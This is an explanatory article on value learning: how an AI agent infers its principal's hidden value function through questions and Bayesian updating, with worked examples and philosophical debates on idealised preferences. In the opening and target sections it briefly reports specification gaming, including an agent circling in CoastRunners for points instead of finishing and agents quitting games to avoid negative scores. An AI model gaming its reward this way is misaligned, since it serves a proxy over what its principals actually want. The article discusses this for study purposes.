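# Learning a hidden value function by questioning the person an AI agent serves

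## An agent that must learn what its principal values

Value learning is the problem of building an artificial agent that uses evidence to work out what its principal wants and then acts accordingly. The principal is the person, group or other reference source on whose behalf the agent acts. The agent cannot observe the principal's values directly, but it can watch the principal's behaviour and ask questions. Medical decision aids, household robots and chat assistants all face versions of this problem, and one small set of definitions covers them.

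A designer could instead write the goal down in advance, but this often goes wrong. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) cite agents that quit a game early because staying in it risked negative scores. An agent that maximises a written goal has no reason to protect anything the goal leaves out. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a machine told to rid a human body of cancer without harming the patient. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects.

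Learning from labelled examples helps, but examples also leave gaps. A training set that rates happy people high and suffering people low does not determine how to rate a mechanical doll that imitates happiness. Soares therefore wants a system that finds such gaps and asks its operators about them. He considers this an open problem because a naive system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and not ask whether brains matter until long after the programmers had lost interest.

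### The decision, the target and the questions

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives a compact version of the set-up. An agent must take one decision, from a fixed list, on behalf of a user. Each decision d leads to each outcome s with a known probability. A function u attaches a number to every outcome, and the expected value of a decision is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the decision makes each outcome:

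EU(d, u) = sum over outcomes s of P(s | d) × u(s)

The agent should take the decision with the highest expected value. It knows everything in the formula except u, the target value function, which measures how good each outcome is by the standard the agent ought to serve. That standard might be what the principal wants today, or what they would want if they were better informed or more reflective (their idealised preferences).

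A query is any request the agent makes to the principal for information about the target. Examples are "Do you prefer A or B?" and "Show me how you would do it." Each query has a set of possible answers and, in Boutilier's model, a cost, which covers the principal's mental effort and the time the exchange takes.

Most machine-learning work deals with tasks that unfold over many steps, where the target is usually a reward function. A reward function gives a value to each step, based on the state of the world and the action the agent takes, and the value of a course of action is the total. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. Their reward function has three weights, for keeping off the rug, not getting it dirty and reaching the goal. Learning the target means learning those three weights. The robot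 then looks for the policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that earns the most total reward.

Regret is how much less value an agent achieved, measured by the true target, than an agent that knew the target would have achieved. An agent can have a poor estimate of u and still have zero regret if the estimate happens to lead to the right decision.

### Three plans and two candidate targets

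Suppose the agent must choose plan A, B or C, and its principal's hidden value function is either u1 or u2, each with probability 1/2.

| Plan | Value if u1 is the target | Value if u2 is the target | Expected value before asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the agent does not ask, it picks C, which has an expected value of 6, compared with 5 for each of the other two plans. C is not the best plan under u1 or u2. The agent picks it only because it does not know which candidate is true, and the regret is 4 either way.

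Now suppose the agent can ask "A or B?" and the answer is perfectly reliable. An answer of A means the target is u1. The agent carries out whichever option the principal names, which yields 10 in either case. The question raises the expected value from 6 to 10, so its value of information is 4.

The gain from asking depends on the decision at hand as much as on the agent's ignorance. If C had been worth 10 under both candidates, the same answer would have taught the agent just as much about its principal but would not have improved its decision. Boutilier makes this point about elicitation in general, noting that an agent can usually find the best decision without fully knowing the user's preferences and can ignore any information whose burden outweighs its benefit.

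### Learning from an unreliable answer

Real principals hesitate, misread questions and slip. To learn from them the agent needs an answer model, which is its assumption about how likely each answer is, given each possible target. With an answer model in hand, the rest is Bayes' rule. The agent starts with a prior probability P(u) for every candidate, asks query q, hears answer a, and revises:

P(u | q, a) = P(a | q, u) × P(u) ÷ [sum over all candidates v of P(a | q, v) × P(v)]

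Candidates that made the answer likely gain probability, and candidates that made it unlikely lose some.

Boutilier keeps the answer model simple, with a fixed rate of wrong answers for each type of question. The more common choice today is the Boltzmann model, in which better options are chosen more often and errors are rarer the larger the difference in value. For a choice between two options x and y it reads:

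P(principal picks x | u) = exp(β u(x)) ÷ [exp(β u(x)) + exp(β u(y))]

Dividing by the numerator gives 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−β (u(x) − u(y)))], so only the difference in value matters. β measures how dependable the principal is. At β = 0, the two answers are equally likely. In the limit as β goes to infinity, the principal always picks the better option, and each answer becomes a hard constraint, u(x) ≥ u(y), that rules out every candidate that violates it. The remaining candidates form the feasible set.

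Psychologists and economists already used the Boltzmann model widely, and Jeon and colleagues add a derivation to justify it. If a person is satisfied with an option that is, on average, within some margin of the best, many patterns of choice fit that description. The Boltzmann model is the one that assumes the least beyond it (in technical terms, it has maximum entropy). A wider margin means a lower β. This is a reasonable argument for using the model as a default, but it doesn't establish that people's errors follow the pattern.

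In the running example, let β be 0.1. If u1 is the target, the principal answers A to "A or B?" with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. If u2 is the target, the probability is 0.27. The agent therefore raises its probability for u1 from 0.5 to 0.73 when it hears A. Plan A is now worth 7.3 in expectation and C is still worth 6, so the agent switches to A. If the principal is much less dependable, with β = 0.03, the same answer raises the probability of u1 only to 0.57. Plan A is then worth 5.7, so the agent stays with C.

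The conclusion therefore depends on β, which the agent assumed before the conversation. After a single answer of A, an agent that assumed β = 1 would put the probability of u1 above 0.9999. If the principal's true β were 0.1, u1 would be wrong in about 27% of such cases. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from both theory and experiment, that setting β too high is especially harmful to the inferred reward, and that estimating β from the person's behaviour avoids much of this harm.

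### Where the problem came from

The oldest line of research is utility elicitation in decision analysis. Its standard tool is a gamble that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's work in the 1940s. An interviewer describes a health condition and a pill that cures it with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death, then varies p until the patient is indifferent between taking the pill and living with the condition. If the patient is indifferent at p = 0.8, life with the condition has a utility of 0.8, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

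The method is slow. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) uses a model of prenatal testing with more than 70 relevant outcomes, far too many to cover in one interview. Clinicians had often assumed a single utility function for everybody instead, which led, for example, to a recommendation to test all pregnant women over 35. But the best choice depended heavily on how each woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

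Chajewska and colleagues treated the utility function as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution, rather than trying to determine it exactly. They proposed to estimate the distribution from databases of earlier patients. Their algorithm asks the question with the highest value of information, updates on the answer and stops when the expected regret falls below a set threshold. This work already contained nearly all the elements of the modern problem. Boutilier added a way to plan whole sequences of questions, by treating elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process (the POMDP of his title), a standard model of sequential decisions under incomplete information.

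Artificial intelligence researchers came to the same problem from a different direction. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first methods for it. The task is to infer a reward function from behaviour that the observer assumes is optimal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward function. Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit any given behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere.

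In standard inverse reinforcement learning, the learner only watches the human. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) turns the problem into a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what it is, so the human has a reason to teach the robot.

Writers worried about very powerful machines wanted the idea for a different purpose. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that an agent built to maximise a reward signal will often act in conflict with human goals, because maximising the signal is not one of them. He proposed "value learners", agents that can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, provided the designers specify what counts as evidence about it, which is the answer model described above. This is a demanding requirement, because Bayes' rule can be applied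 to any answer model, and applying it does not by itself show that the model is right.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the most widely used strand of this research. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to two independent proposals in 2011 for learning from people's preferences between behaviours. They also explain why asking people to compare behaviours can be more appealing than watching demonstrations: comparisons are easier to give and don't require a person who can perform the task well. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues showed a human overseer pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They aimed to reach behaviour the overseer preferred in as few queries as possible. Developers later applied the technique to large language models.

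The full Bayesian update is often intractable, as Jeon and colleagues note, and much of the work instead uses only the single reward function that makes the answers most likely. This discards the agent's uncertainty. In the running example at β = 0.03, an agent that kept only the best-fitting candidate would adopt u1 after hearing the answer A and carry out plan A, for an expected value of 5.7, although plan C would give 6.

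Researchers are still working on learning targets with more internal structure. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn what each of several named values means in a given setting and how much it matters to a particular person. They tested their algorithms on a simulated firefighting task and on route choice in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. They know of no proposal that addresses the whole value learning problem.

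### Learning enough for one task, and learning everything

How much of u the agent needs to learn depends on how it will use u. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on comparisons, distinguishes two kinds of learner. A narrow learner learns its principal's current goals, for example that she wants an appointment on Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone. An ambitious learner learns her preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if she died tomorrow.

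In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah defines ambitious value learning as learning an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, so that a system more capable than people can optimise it and do better for them than they could for themselves. He assumes unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place a person in any simulated situation, with false memories to match, and record what they do. He makes these extreme assumptions to ask whether such a utility function could be defined even then. He doubts that it could, and adds that a good definition would still leave practical dangers, such as an agent acting on its estimate before the estimate has settled.

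The ambitious version is harder because optimisation can amplify errors in the learned function. When choosing among three plans, the agent only needs to tell u1 from u2, and a mistake reduces the value achieved by at most 10. An agent free to search all possible plans will choose the outcome its learned function scores highest, which may well be one that no question covered and that the function scores wrongly. Soares's mechanical dolls are an example. A function that is safe to optimise without limit has to be right even about outcomes on which the principal has never had to form an opinion.

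Christiano adds that people often give inconsistent answers even on simple matters, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and he doubts that a single notion of "what I want" exists in many such cases. A reader of Shah's essay made the related point that different life experiences would make someone a different person, with different values. Shah replied that anyone who accepts this has good reason to think the search for a true human utility function is doomed, along with every other scheme in which a machine maximises one.

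Nearly all the working methods described so far are narrow, and Christiano concedes that the narrow version has its own difficulty. A sufficiently clever machine will be able to make much better long-term plans than humans can, and it is not clear that learning to help with tasks like scheduling an appointment would be enough to guide those plans. He responds that some narrow goals have broad effects, such as "remain in effective control of the AI systems I deploy" and "understand better what I want". An agent that learned these robustly could pursue them with all its ingenuity without first settling its principal's views on population ethics, and it could keep asking questions as circumstances changed. Whether that is enough remains open, and Christiano himself wrote that the relationship between narrow learning and the control of superintelligent systems was not well understood.

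## What the hidden target is, and in what sense it is hidden

Whether a learner is narrow or ambitious, its designers must decide what the function u measures. "What the principal wants" can mean several things, and these can call for different actions. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six candidates, and one small case is enough to show how five of them differ.

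### Five targets and one shopping list

Suppose Henrik, who lives alone and has high blood pressure, uses an AI agent to buy his food. He types "Get the same as last week." Last week he gave a party for thirty people, but he means his usual order of a week's low-salt ready meals and some grapefruit juice. He leaves most of the ready meals uneaten because on most evenings he buys a frozen pizza instead. He knows what the salt does to him, and he would still choose the pizza if he knew every fact. He doesn't know that grapefruit juice interferes with his blood-pressure medicine, and he would stop drinking it if he did.

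| Target | The agent does ... | What it buys for Henrik |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the principal tells it to do | Party food for thirty |
| Expressed intentions | what the principal intends it to do | Low-salt meals and grapefruit juice |
| Revealed preferences | what the principal's behaviour shows he prefers | Pizza and grapefruit juice |
| Informed preferences | what he would want if he were rational and informed | Pizza, no juice |
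| Interests | what is objectively best for him | Low-salt meals, no juice |

Gabriel's sixth candidate is values, meaning what the agent morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Values matter when the principal's good conflicts with other people's claims. Stealing the groceries might be in Henrik's interest, but that wouldn't entitle him or his agent to steal them.

Researchers broadly agree that an agent should not follow instructions literally. Gabriel gives the examples of King Midas and of an agent that learned to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners by circling to collect points, without ever finishing the race. Serving the principal's intentions is better, but it requires much knowledge of language, culture and institutions. Even an agent with all this knowledge would still buy the juice, because Henrik's intention is based on a mistake. A fast-working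 agent would also face many choices about which its principal had formed no intention.

Revealed preferences have the advantage that the agent can infer them from choices it observes. Gabriel's main objection is that people's choices are a poor guide to what is good for them. Ignorance, addiction and heavy discounting of the future lead people to choose things that harm them. People who have had few opportunities may also hope for less, so an agent that learned from their choices would mistake deprivation for contentment. Behaviour also shows only how people handle the choices they face, which seldom include emergencies.

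If the target is Henrik's informed preferences, the juice leaves his basket but the pizza stays. Gabriel, following Hume, notes that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including harming oneself or others. Only an agent that targets Henrik's interests gets him low-salt meals without the juice, and it has to overrule his informed choice of pizza to do so. Gabriel thinks people disagree relatively little about the core of well-being, in which he includes health, security, social relationships and autonomy. But an agent that replaces a competent adult's pizza with soup takes away some of his autonomy for the sake of his health, so agreeing on the list doesn't settle how to weigh one against the other.

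How an agent that learns by asking should interpret an answer depends on the target. If the target is Henrik's instructions, what he says settles what to do and cannot be mistaken. If the target is his intentions, he can misspeak, but a follow-up question ("For thirty people again?") will usually correct the mistake. If the target is his informed preferences, he can say "yes, include the juice" clearly, sincerely and repeatedly, and still be wrong, so the agent's answer model has to include the probability of such errors. If the target is his interests, Henrik's answers are one source of evidence among several, and his doctor is a better source on grapefruit.

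### What a better-informed self would want

Philosophers worked on idealised preferences long before anyone wanted to build them into a machine. An essay on the online forum LessWrong, co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88, traces the idea from Sidgwick in 1874 through Rawls and Harsanyi to Railton (1986). It starts from cases like a man reaching for a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. The desire he would have if he knew the facts is a better guide to what is good for him than his actual desire.

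The simplest version of the idea, that a thing is good for you if you would want it when fully informed, soon fails. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the starting times. Her fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look up anything. Railton's version avoids this by asking what the informed self would want for the actual one. On his definition, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and made no errors of thought or of reasoning about means. Theories of this kind are known as ideal-advisor accounts. If A is the actual person and A+ the advisor, the target is:

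u(s) = how strongly A+ wants outcome s for A

The agent can put questions to A. It cannot put them to A+, who doesn't exist.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, adapted the idea for a very powerful AI. In his starting example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but in Yudkowsky's terms his *volition* is box B, and handing him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should begin by acting on the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind. He defined this as what people would want if they "knew more", which gives Fred box B, and "thought faster", so that someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would notice a simpler way. They would also be more the people they wished they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes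 to become someone who hates nobody, his extrapolated volition would not include the murder. The extrapolation also includes how people would influence one another in life, instead of extrapolating each person separately.

The remaining clauses limit when the AI may act on the result. It should act where the extrapolations converge and where different people's wishes agree, and people's own wishes about the extrapolation should govern how it runs. Yudkowsky gave names to three things that can go wrong:

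- *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when someone would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't.
- *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at a long distance the wish would be incomprehensible to him.

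Henrik and his juice are a short-distance case. For long distances, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be more willing to protect something than to impose it. If there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake for reasons nobody can understand now, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a fair reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

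According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered his essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it, because it conflated a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a good world. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* still presents the idea as a later goal, for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it on complicated targets. Applied to a single principal, the proposal comes very close to an ideal-advisor account, so objections to such accounts also apply to it.

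### Whether the advisor is possible

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the approach is unworkable. The central argument runs as follows:

1. The advisor's wishes can settle what is good for A only if the advisor knows what each life open to A would be like.
2. For some lives, the only way to know this is to live them.
3. Living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.
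4. So the advisor can't live the lives in sequence with its memory intact. It must forget each life before it begins the next, and recover all the memories at the end.
5. The recovered memories would then reach it from a viewpoint very unlike those from which it lived the lives, so it might misjudge them. The process might also drive it mad.

Sobel's example of the bias is the first kiss, which he uses again in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). Someone who has had many kisses cannot find out what a kiss would be like for someone who has had none.

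Sobel made two further objections. First, a person's outlook changes over time, so there is a different advisor for each moment of her life, and the advisors may disagree. Second, an advisor used to perfect knowledge might see A's ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that A would be better off dead.

gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, in summarizing the debate, rejects the demand that the advisor never make a mistake. One could strengthen Sobel's argument by treating lives as computer programs, since a theorem of computability theory then implies that no procedure judges all of them correctly. But this proves too much, because the same reasoning would disqualify any agent with non-trivial ethics, such as one that had to decide whether to disarm a bomb wired to a program that may or may not halt. Once the advisor is allowed to make mistakes, it can also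 work with incomplete information. This seems right if the advisor only gives advice. It helps less if the advisor is supposed to *define* the target, because the advisor can only be wrong by some standard other than its own verdict.

A reader of the same summary suggested accepting that two lives may be incomparable if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one and others the other, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Some rankings would still be clear, such as a day with a good book over a day of baboon attacks. An agent could use such a target by avoiding every option that all the well-informed versions reject, but the target would no longer be a single function.

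The LessWrong essay by crazy88 and a co-author proposes a parliament, inspired by a proposal of Bostrom's. The AI simulates many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and lets them vote and trade. This gives a rule for combining the views of advisors who disagree, and no member needs amnesia. It doesn't obviously answer the worry that the advisors will think A better off dead. Also, no member has lived every life, a badly chosen parliament might consist mostly of insane members, and accurate simulations of people might have moral claims of their own. The essay defends the parliament by arguing that it only has to help an AI find out, with reasonable accuracy, what is good for someone, and does not have to be what makes it good.

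But accuracy requires a fact to be accurate about, which raises an objection from Enoch (2005). We have reason to replace a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be correct, and nobody would have a reason to improve it. Likewise, if a person's desires are what make things good for her, there seems to be no reason to correct them. Sobel (2009) replies with the example of an ice cream tasting. The designers of a careful tasting have tasters cleanse their palates and vary the order of the flavours, but they don't need a view about which flavour ought to win. They only want the tasters to react to the ice cream as it really is. A desire that rests on a false picture of its object is, in a sense, not a desire for that object. Henrik wants a harmless juice, so in this sense he doesn't want the juice in the carton,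 which is harmful.

This is a good answer for Henrik. It also makes the 1994 argument more important, because Sobel grants that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it fails to accurately forecast what the options would be like. He still regards informed-desire accounts as the most plausible existing theories of well-being.

Rosati (1995) objected to the advisor on different grounds. Norlin (1995), reviewing *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, sets out Rosati's two arguments, one of which concerns the advisor's authority. It assumes that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that an advisor who fully grasps her options needs emotional capacities that the person may lack. For example, to see how much it hurts the person's friends when she freely points out their faults, the advisor must feel for those friends. But an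 advisor with such feelings may care about different things, and a person without them may not care what the advisor wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like her to.

Norlin replies that whether real people would be moved by their advisors is an empirical matter. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues that becoming fully informed changes a person in ways that benefit her, so her informed judgements keep their authority. That argument seems to need a standard of benefit that doesn't come from the advisor. Sobel points out that nobody feels alienated by advice to try a flavour she would turn out to like. Unlike the taster, though, the woman in Rosati's case would have to change her character. Yudkowsky's notion of distance describes the same difficulty. He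 proposes letting distant selves forbid more readily than they command, which would limit the harm but not remove the difficulty.

Rosati also argues that the advisor is incoherent. One example is a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no character of its own, and so no basis for preferring one life to the other. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible.

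Both critics object to requiring *full* information, so the most promising reply is to require less. Norlin suggests counting a person as informed when she knows everything she is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept the result. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends a similar standard. He rejects as untenable a standard based on the preferences people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, and instead uses the preferences they can form from accurate information and considered judgement. Information and consistency both come in degrees, and he lets the amount required vary with the person and the choice. The critics he answers say that setting this amount itself requires value judgements. Even so, the modest standard is better supported than full information, because it avoids the objections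 about first kisses and the chameleon-like advisor.

### Whether there is one function to find

Each of these accounts, once made precise enough for an agent to use, becomes a function that assigns every outcome a number. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that people's values have this form. The "preferentist" approach they criticise holds, among other things, that people act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function and that aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences. They argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from their reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing. The results vary with context and over time, and people even reverse a preference when the form of the question changes.

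A utility function also requires complete preferences, so that of any two options one is better or the two are exactly equal. Suppose a student cannot rank a career in medicine against one in music. If the reason were that the two have equal value, a slightly higher salary in medicine should settle the matter:

if u(medicine) = u(music) and u(medicine + £500) > u(medicine), then u(medicine + £500) > u(music)

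If she still can't rank them after the raise, no single assignment of numbers describes her.

The three plans from the earlier example show how this can mislead an agent that asks questions. In that example, u1 and u2 were rival hypotheses about one hidden function, and the question "A or B?" was worth 4. Suppose instead that u1 measures the principal's privacy and u2 her safety, and that she cares about both but has never weighed one against the other. The table of numbers is the same, and no plan beats another on both measures, but the question no longer has a hidden answer to uncover. If pressed, she may say A. An agent that assumes a single function will then conclude that she cares only about privacy and carry out plan A, which scores zero for safety. It rejects plan C, which does moderately well on both, because it mistook two things she cares about for rival hypotheses about one function.

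Researchers can represent such a principal with several functions, or with ranges of values instead of single numbers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and reject preferences as the target for broad AI systems. They want a general assistant to meet standards for a good assistant, and they think the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards.

A single function may still serve as an approximation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves allow that learning a reward function suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For example, the owner of a rug can probably say how long a detour her robot should make to keep it clean. In such cases, if the learned function is within ε of the true value for every option, the option it ranks highest is worth at most 2ε less than the best one, because the function can overrate the former by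 at most ε and underrate the latter by at most ε.

The guarantee requires the error to stay small for every option the agent considers, which becomes harder to ensure as the agent searches more widely. It also requires a true value for the learned function to be close to. In a comment on crazy88's essay, Yudkowsky uses chess to show why that value needs a definition. No computer can calculate perfect play, but the rules determine which positions are won, so programmers know what their programs approximate. He wanted extrapolated volition to do the same for human values, by specifying a procedure that an AI could approximate. He conceded that it isn't simple to get a coherent utility function out of an accurate model of a messy human being. So the approximation reply works for the rug, where the owner's considered trade-off is the standard. It can't work for an ambitious learner until someone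 has specified the ideal, and even then the procedure might return several rankings with no basis for choosing among them.

### Hidden from view, and hidden from every test

If a target function does exist, an agent may be unable to see it for very different reasons, which have different consequences for anyone trying to learn it.

Sometimes the agent can't observe the target directly but can measure it. Kosoy, in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, imagines a robot that must sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see every ball and bin but can't tell how well it is doing, because it doesn't know which metal is heavier. It can find out by weighing a ball. Krueger and colleagues (2016) had studied a simple form of this problem, in which the agent takes a fixed penalty to observe its reward and sees it at once. According to Kosoy, they gave experimental results but no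 theoretical bound on regret. She allows experiments that take time and do damage. In one of her examples, an AI makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look inside, but doing so disrupts the machinery and ruins whatever it has made. The AI should therefore look occasionally, to learn what the levers do, and otherwise keep the shutter closed. Questioning a person is the same kind of problem, since it provides information but has drawbacks and can't go on all the time.

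Sometimes a difference between two candidate targets stays hidden because it makes no difference to anything. If the agent doubles every value in the table of three plans and adds 3, then for every decision d

EU(d, 2u + 3) = 2 × EU(d, u) + 3

and the plans keep their order. No choice the principal makes could reveal which of the two functions is "really" hers, and the agent loses nothing by not knowing. Reward functions over many steps have further equivalences of this harmless kind.

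The serious case has both features, so no test can tell the candidates apart and the right action depends on which is true. In a minimal example from Kosoy, an agent has two actions, each leading to a different state, and it receives the same observation whatever happens. Under one hypothesis, the first action's state is worth 1 and the second's is worth 0. The rival hypothesis reverses these values. The agent can't learn which hypothesis is true, even though nothing is irreversible and it knows exactly how its actions change the state. The two hypotheses assign the same probability to any given observation, so the likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule and the agent's probabilities for the hypotheses never change.

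If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the agent earns an average of 0.5 a round however it behaves, while an agent that knew the truth would earn 1. The expected regret is 500 after 1,000 rounds and keeps growing at the same rate.

Replacing the unseen reward with its expected value given the agent's current beliefs doesn't solve the problem. The expected total stays the same, but the regret changes. In the example, every action now scores 0.5. The benchmark agent knows how the world works but is scored as if it didn't know the reward, so it also scores 0.5. Regret is therefore zero, even if the agent chooses the worthless action every time.

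Kosoy attributes the problem to attaching rewards to states that are only labels in a model. She contrasts someone who values the welfare of a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition affects nothing observable with someone who donates to protect people in Africa from malaria. The donor may never see the people she helps, but their existence and health are measurable.

She fixes this by defining states by their observable consequences. An *instrumental state* is a complete set of predictions: the probability of every observation given each action, and the state that follows each action and observation. Two situations that yield all the same predictions are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward. The two states in the example therefore become one, and the rival hypotheses can no longer be stated.

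One more condition applies to lotteries. If a coin toss puts the world into state x or state y, no experiment can tell this apart from a single state whose predictions are the average of the two. The reward R therefore has to average in the same way:

R(½x + ½y) = ½R(x) + ½R(y)

and likewise for any other odds. R must also be continuous, which means roughly that states with nearly the same predictions have nearly the same reward.

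Kosoy then proves that for every reward function of this kind there is an experiment that yields an unbiased estimate of the reward. The experiment consists of a rule for acting that is certain to stop eventually and a bounded score calculated from what the agent did and saw. The average score equals the reward of the state the world was in when the experiment began. Conversely, any such experiment and score define a reward function of the required kind. A single run can still be badly wrong. If the true reward is 0.3, for example, an experiment might return 1 in three runs out of ten and 0 in the others. The theorem also puts no limit on how long the experiment takes or how much the agent loses by running it. To bound the agent's regret, Kosoy also has to assume that the experiments have a limited average length and that the agent cannot fall into a trap it can't escape.

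The repair rules out some goals that seem reasonable. Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot that could save someone's life by blocking the bullets with its body. The robot will observe nothing after it is destroyed, so in the simplest model, everything that might happen afterwards is the same instrumental state. Its reward therefore can't depend on whether the person survived.

### Measuring an idealised preference

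The experiment is easy to describe for some idealised preferences. The agent can learn whether an informed Henrik would want the juice by telling him about his medicine and asking again. The case of Fred and the diamond is no harder. These preferences are hidden only in the way the weight of the metal was hidden from the robot.

However, the experiment changes the person, much as opening the shutter ruins the paperclips. That alone doesn't defeat the approach, because Kosoy's theorem concerns the state at the start of the experiment, and informing Henrik is a way to learn what the uninformed Henrik was disposed to want. But the agent can't return Henrik to ignorance and try a different explanation, or the same facts in another order, so it can't average over repeated runs. It could pool the results of many people, but it would have to assume that they resemble him.

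A fully informed advisor is different, because no conversation can give Henrik experience of every life open to him. Two hypotheses about his advisor could therefore agree on everything Henrik would say in any conversation he could have, but disagree about whether the advisor wants him to have the pizza. If questions are the agent's only source of evidence, this is the same problem as Kosoy's unlearnable example. The agent could also use a detailed model of Henrik's mind, and Yudkowsky considers it straightforward in principle to predict a person's decisions. But the agent can only check such a model against a Henrik who might actually exist. The model's predictions about a Henrik altered beyond anything that could happen to him would rest on an assumption that no observation had tested.

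The target also depends on how the person is idealised. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* lists several kinds of idealisation, including access to all the relevant information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, and a long process of reflection or negotiation between perspectives. Henrik might keep the pizza after a month of calm reflection but give it up after a vivid experience of what a stroke is like. Both findings could be accurate. Deciding which one counts takes a normative assumption about what is a value and what is a mistake, and the agent can't get that assumption from observing him. It could ask Henrik which procedure he trusts, in the spirit of Yudkowsky's clause about extrapolating people as they wish. But he might change that answer too on reflection, and then the agent would need to know which kind of reflection to rely on.

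Kosoy's repair and the modest standard that Norlin and Fumagalli favour both limit the target to things that some possible test could reveal. An agent whose target is what Henrik would choose if he had accurate information and a month to think can be wrong about him, and can in principle find out that it was. But its target leaves out anything that only a more remote advisor could have told it.

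## Kinds of question and what each answer reveals

Once the agent has a target that questions can reveal, it has to decide what to ask. Henrik's shopping agent could ask him to score a meal out of ten, pick between two meals, or cook one while it watches. Each kind of question makes different demands on Henrik, and its answer rules out a different set of candidate value functions.

### Every answer as a choice from a set of options

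Jeon and colleagues propose a single way to interpret all such answers. They assume that any response is a choice from a set of options, and that the person usually chooses a good one. To learn from the response, the agent needs to know which options the person could have chosen. It also needs a *grounding function*, which translates each option into something the agent could do, because a reward function can score a path across a room but not a sentence or the press of a button.

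If ψ(c) is the behaviour that option c stands for, the answer model is the Boltzmann model extended to any number of options:

P(principal picks c | u) = exp(β u(ψ(c))) ÷ [sum over all options c′ of exp(β u(ψ(c′)))]

As with two options, this becomes a hard constraint if the principal is perfectly reliable: u(ψ(c)) ≥ u(ψ(c′)) for every option c′.

Sometimes the options are explicit, as in "A or B?", but often they are implicit. For example, someone who switches a robot off is choosing what the robot has done so far, followed by standing still, over the rest of the robot's plan.

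An agent that guesses the implicit options wrongly will draw the wrong conclusion. In the three-plan example, with β = 0.1, the principal's answer of A to "A or B?" raised the probability of u1 from 0.5 to 0.73. If the principal was really choosing between A and C, the same answer should raise it only to 0.63, because A and C are closer in value under both candidates.

| Query | Options | What a reliable answer rules out | What it demands of the principal |
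|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Numbers on a scale | Candidates that give the outcome a different value | A steady numerical scale |
| Choice between two outcomes | The two outcomes | Candidates that rank the other outcome higher | Judging two things side by side |
| Standard gamble | Probabilities from 0 to 1 | Candidates that place the outcome elsewhere between the two prizes | Reasoning about imagined risks |
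| Demonstration | Everything the principal could have done | Candidates under which some other behaviour is better | The skill to do the task |
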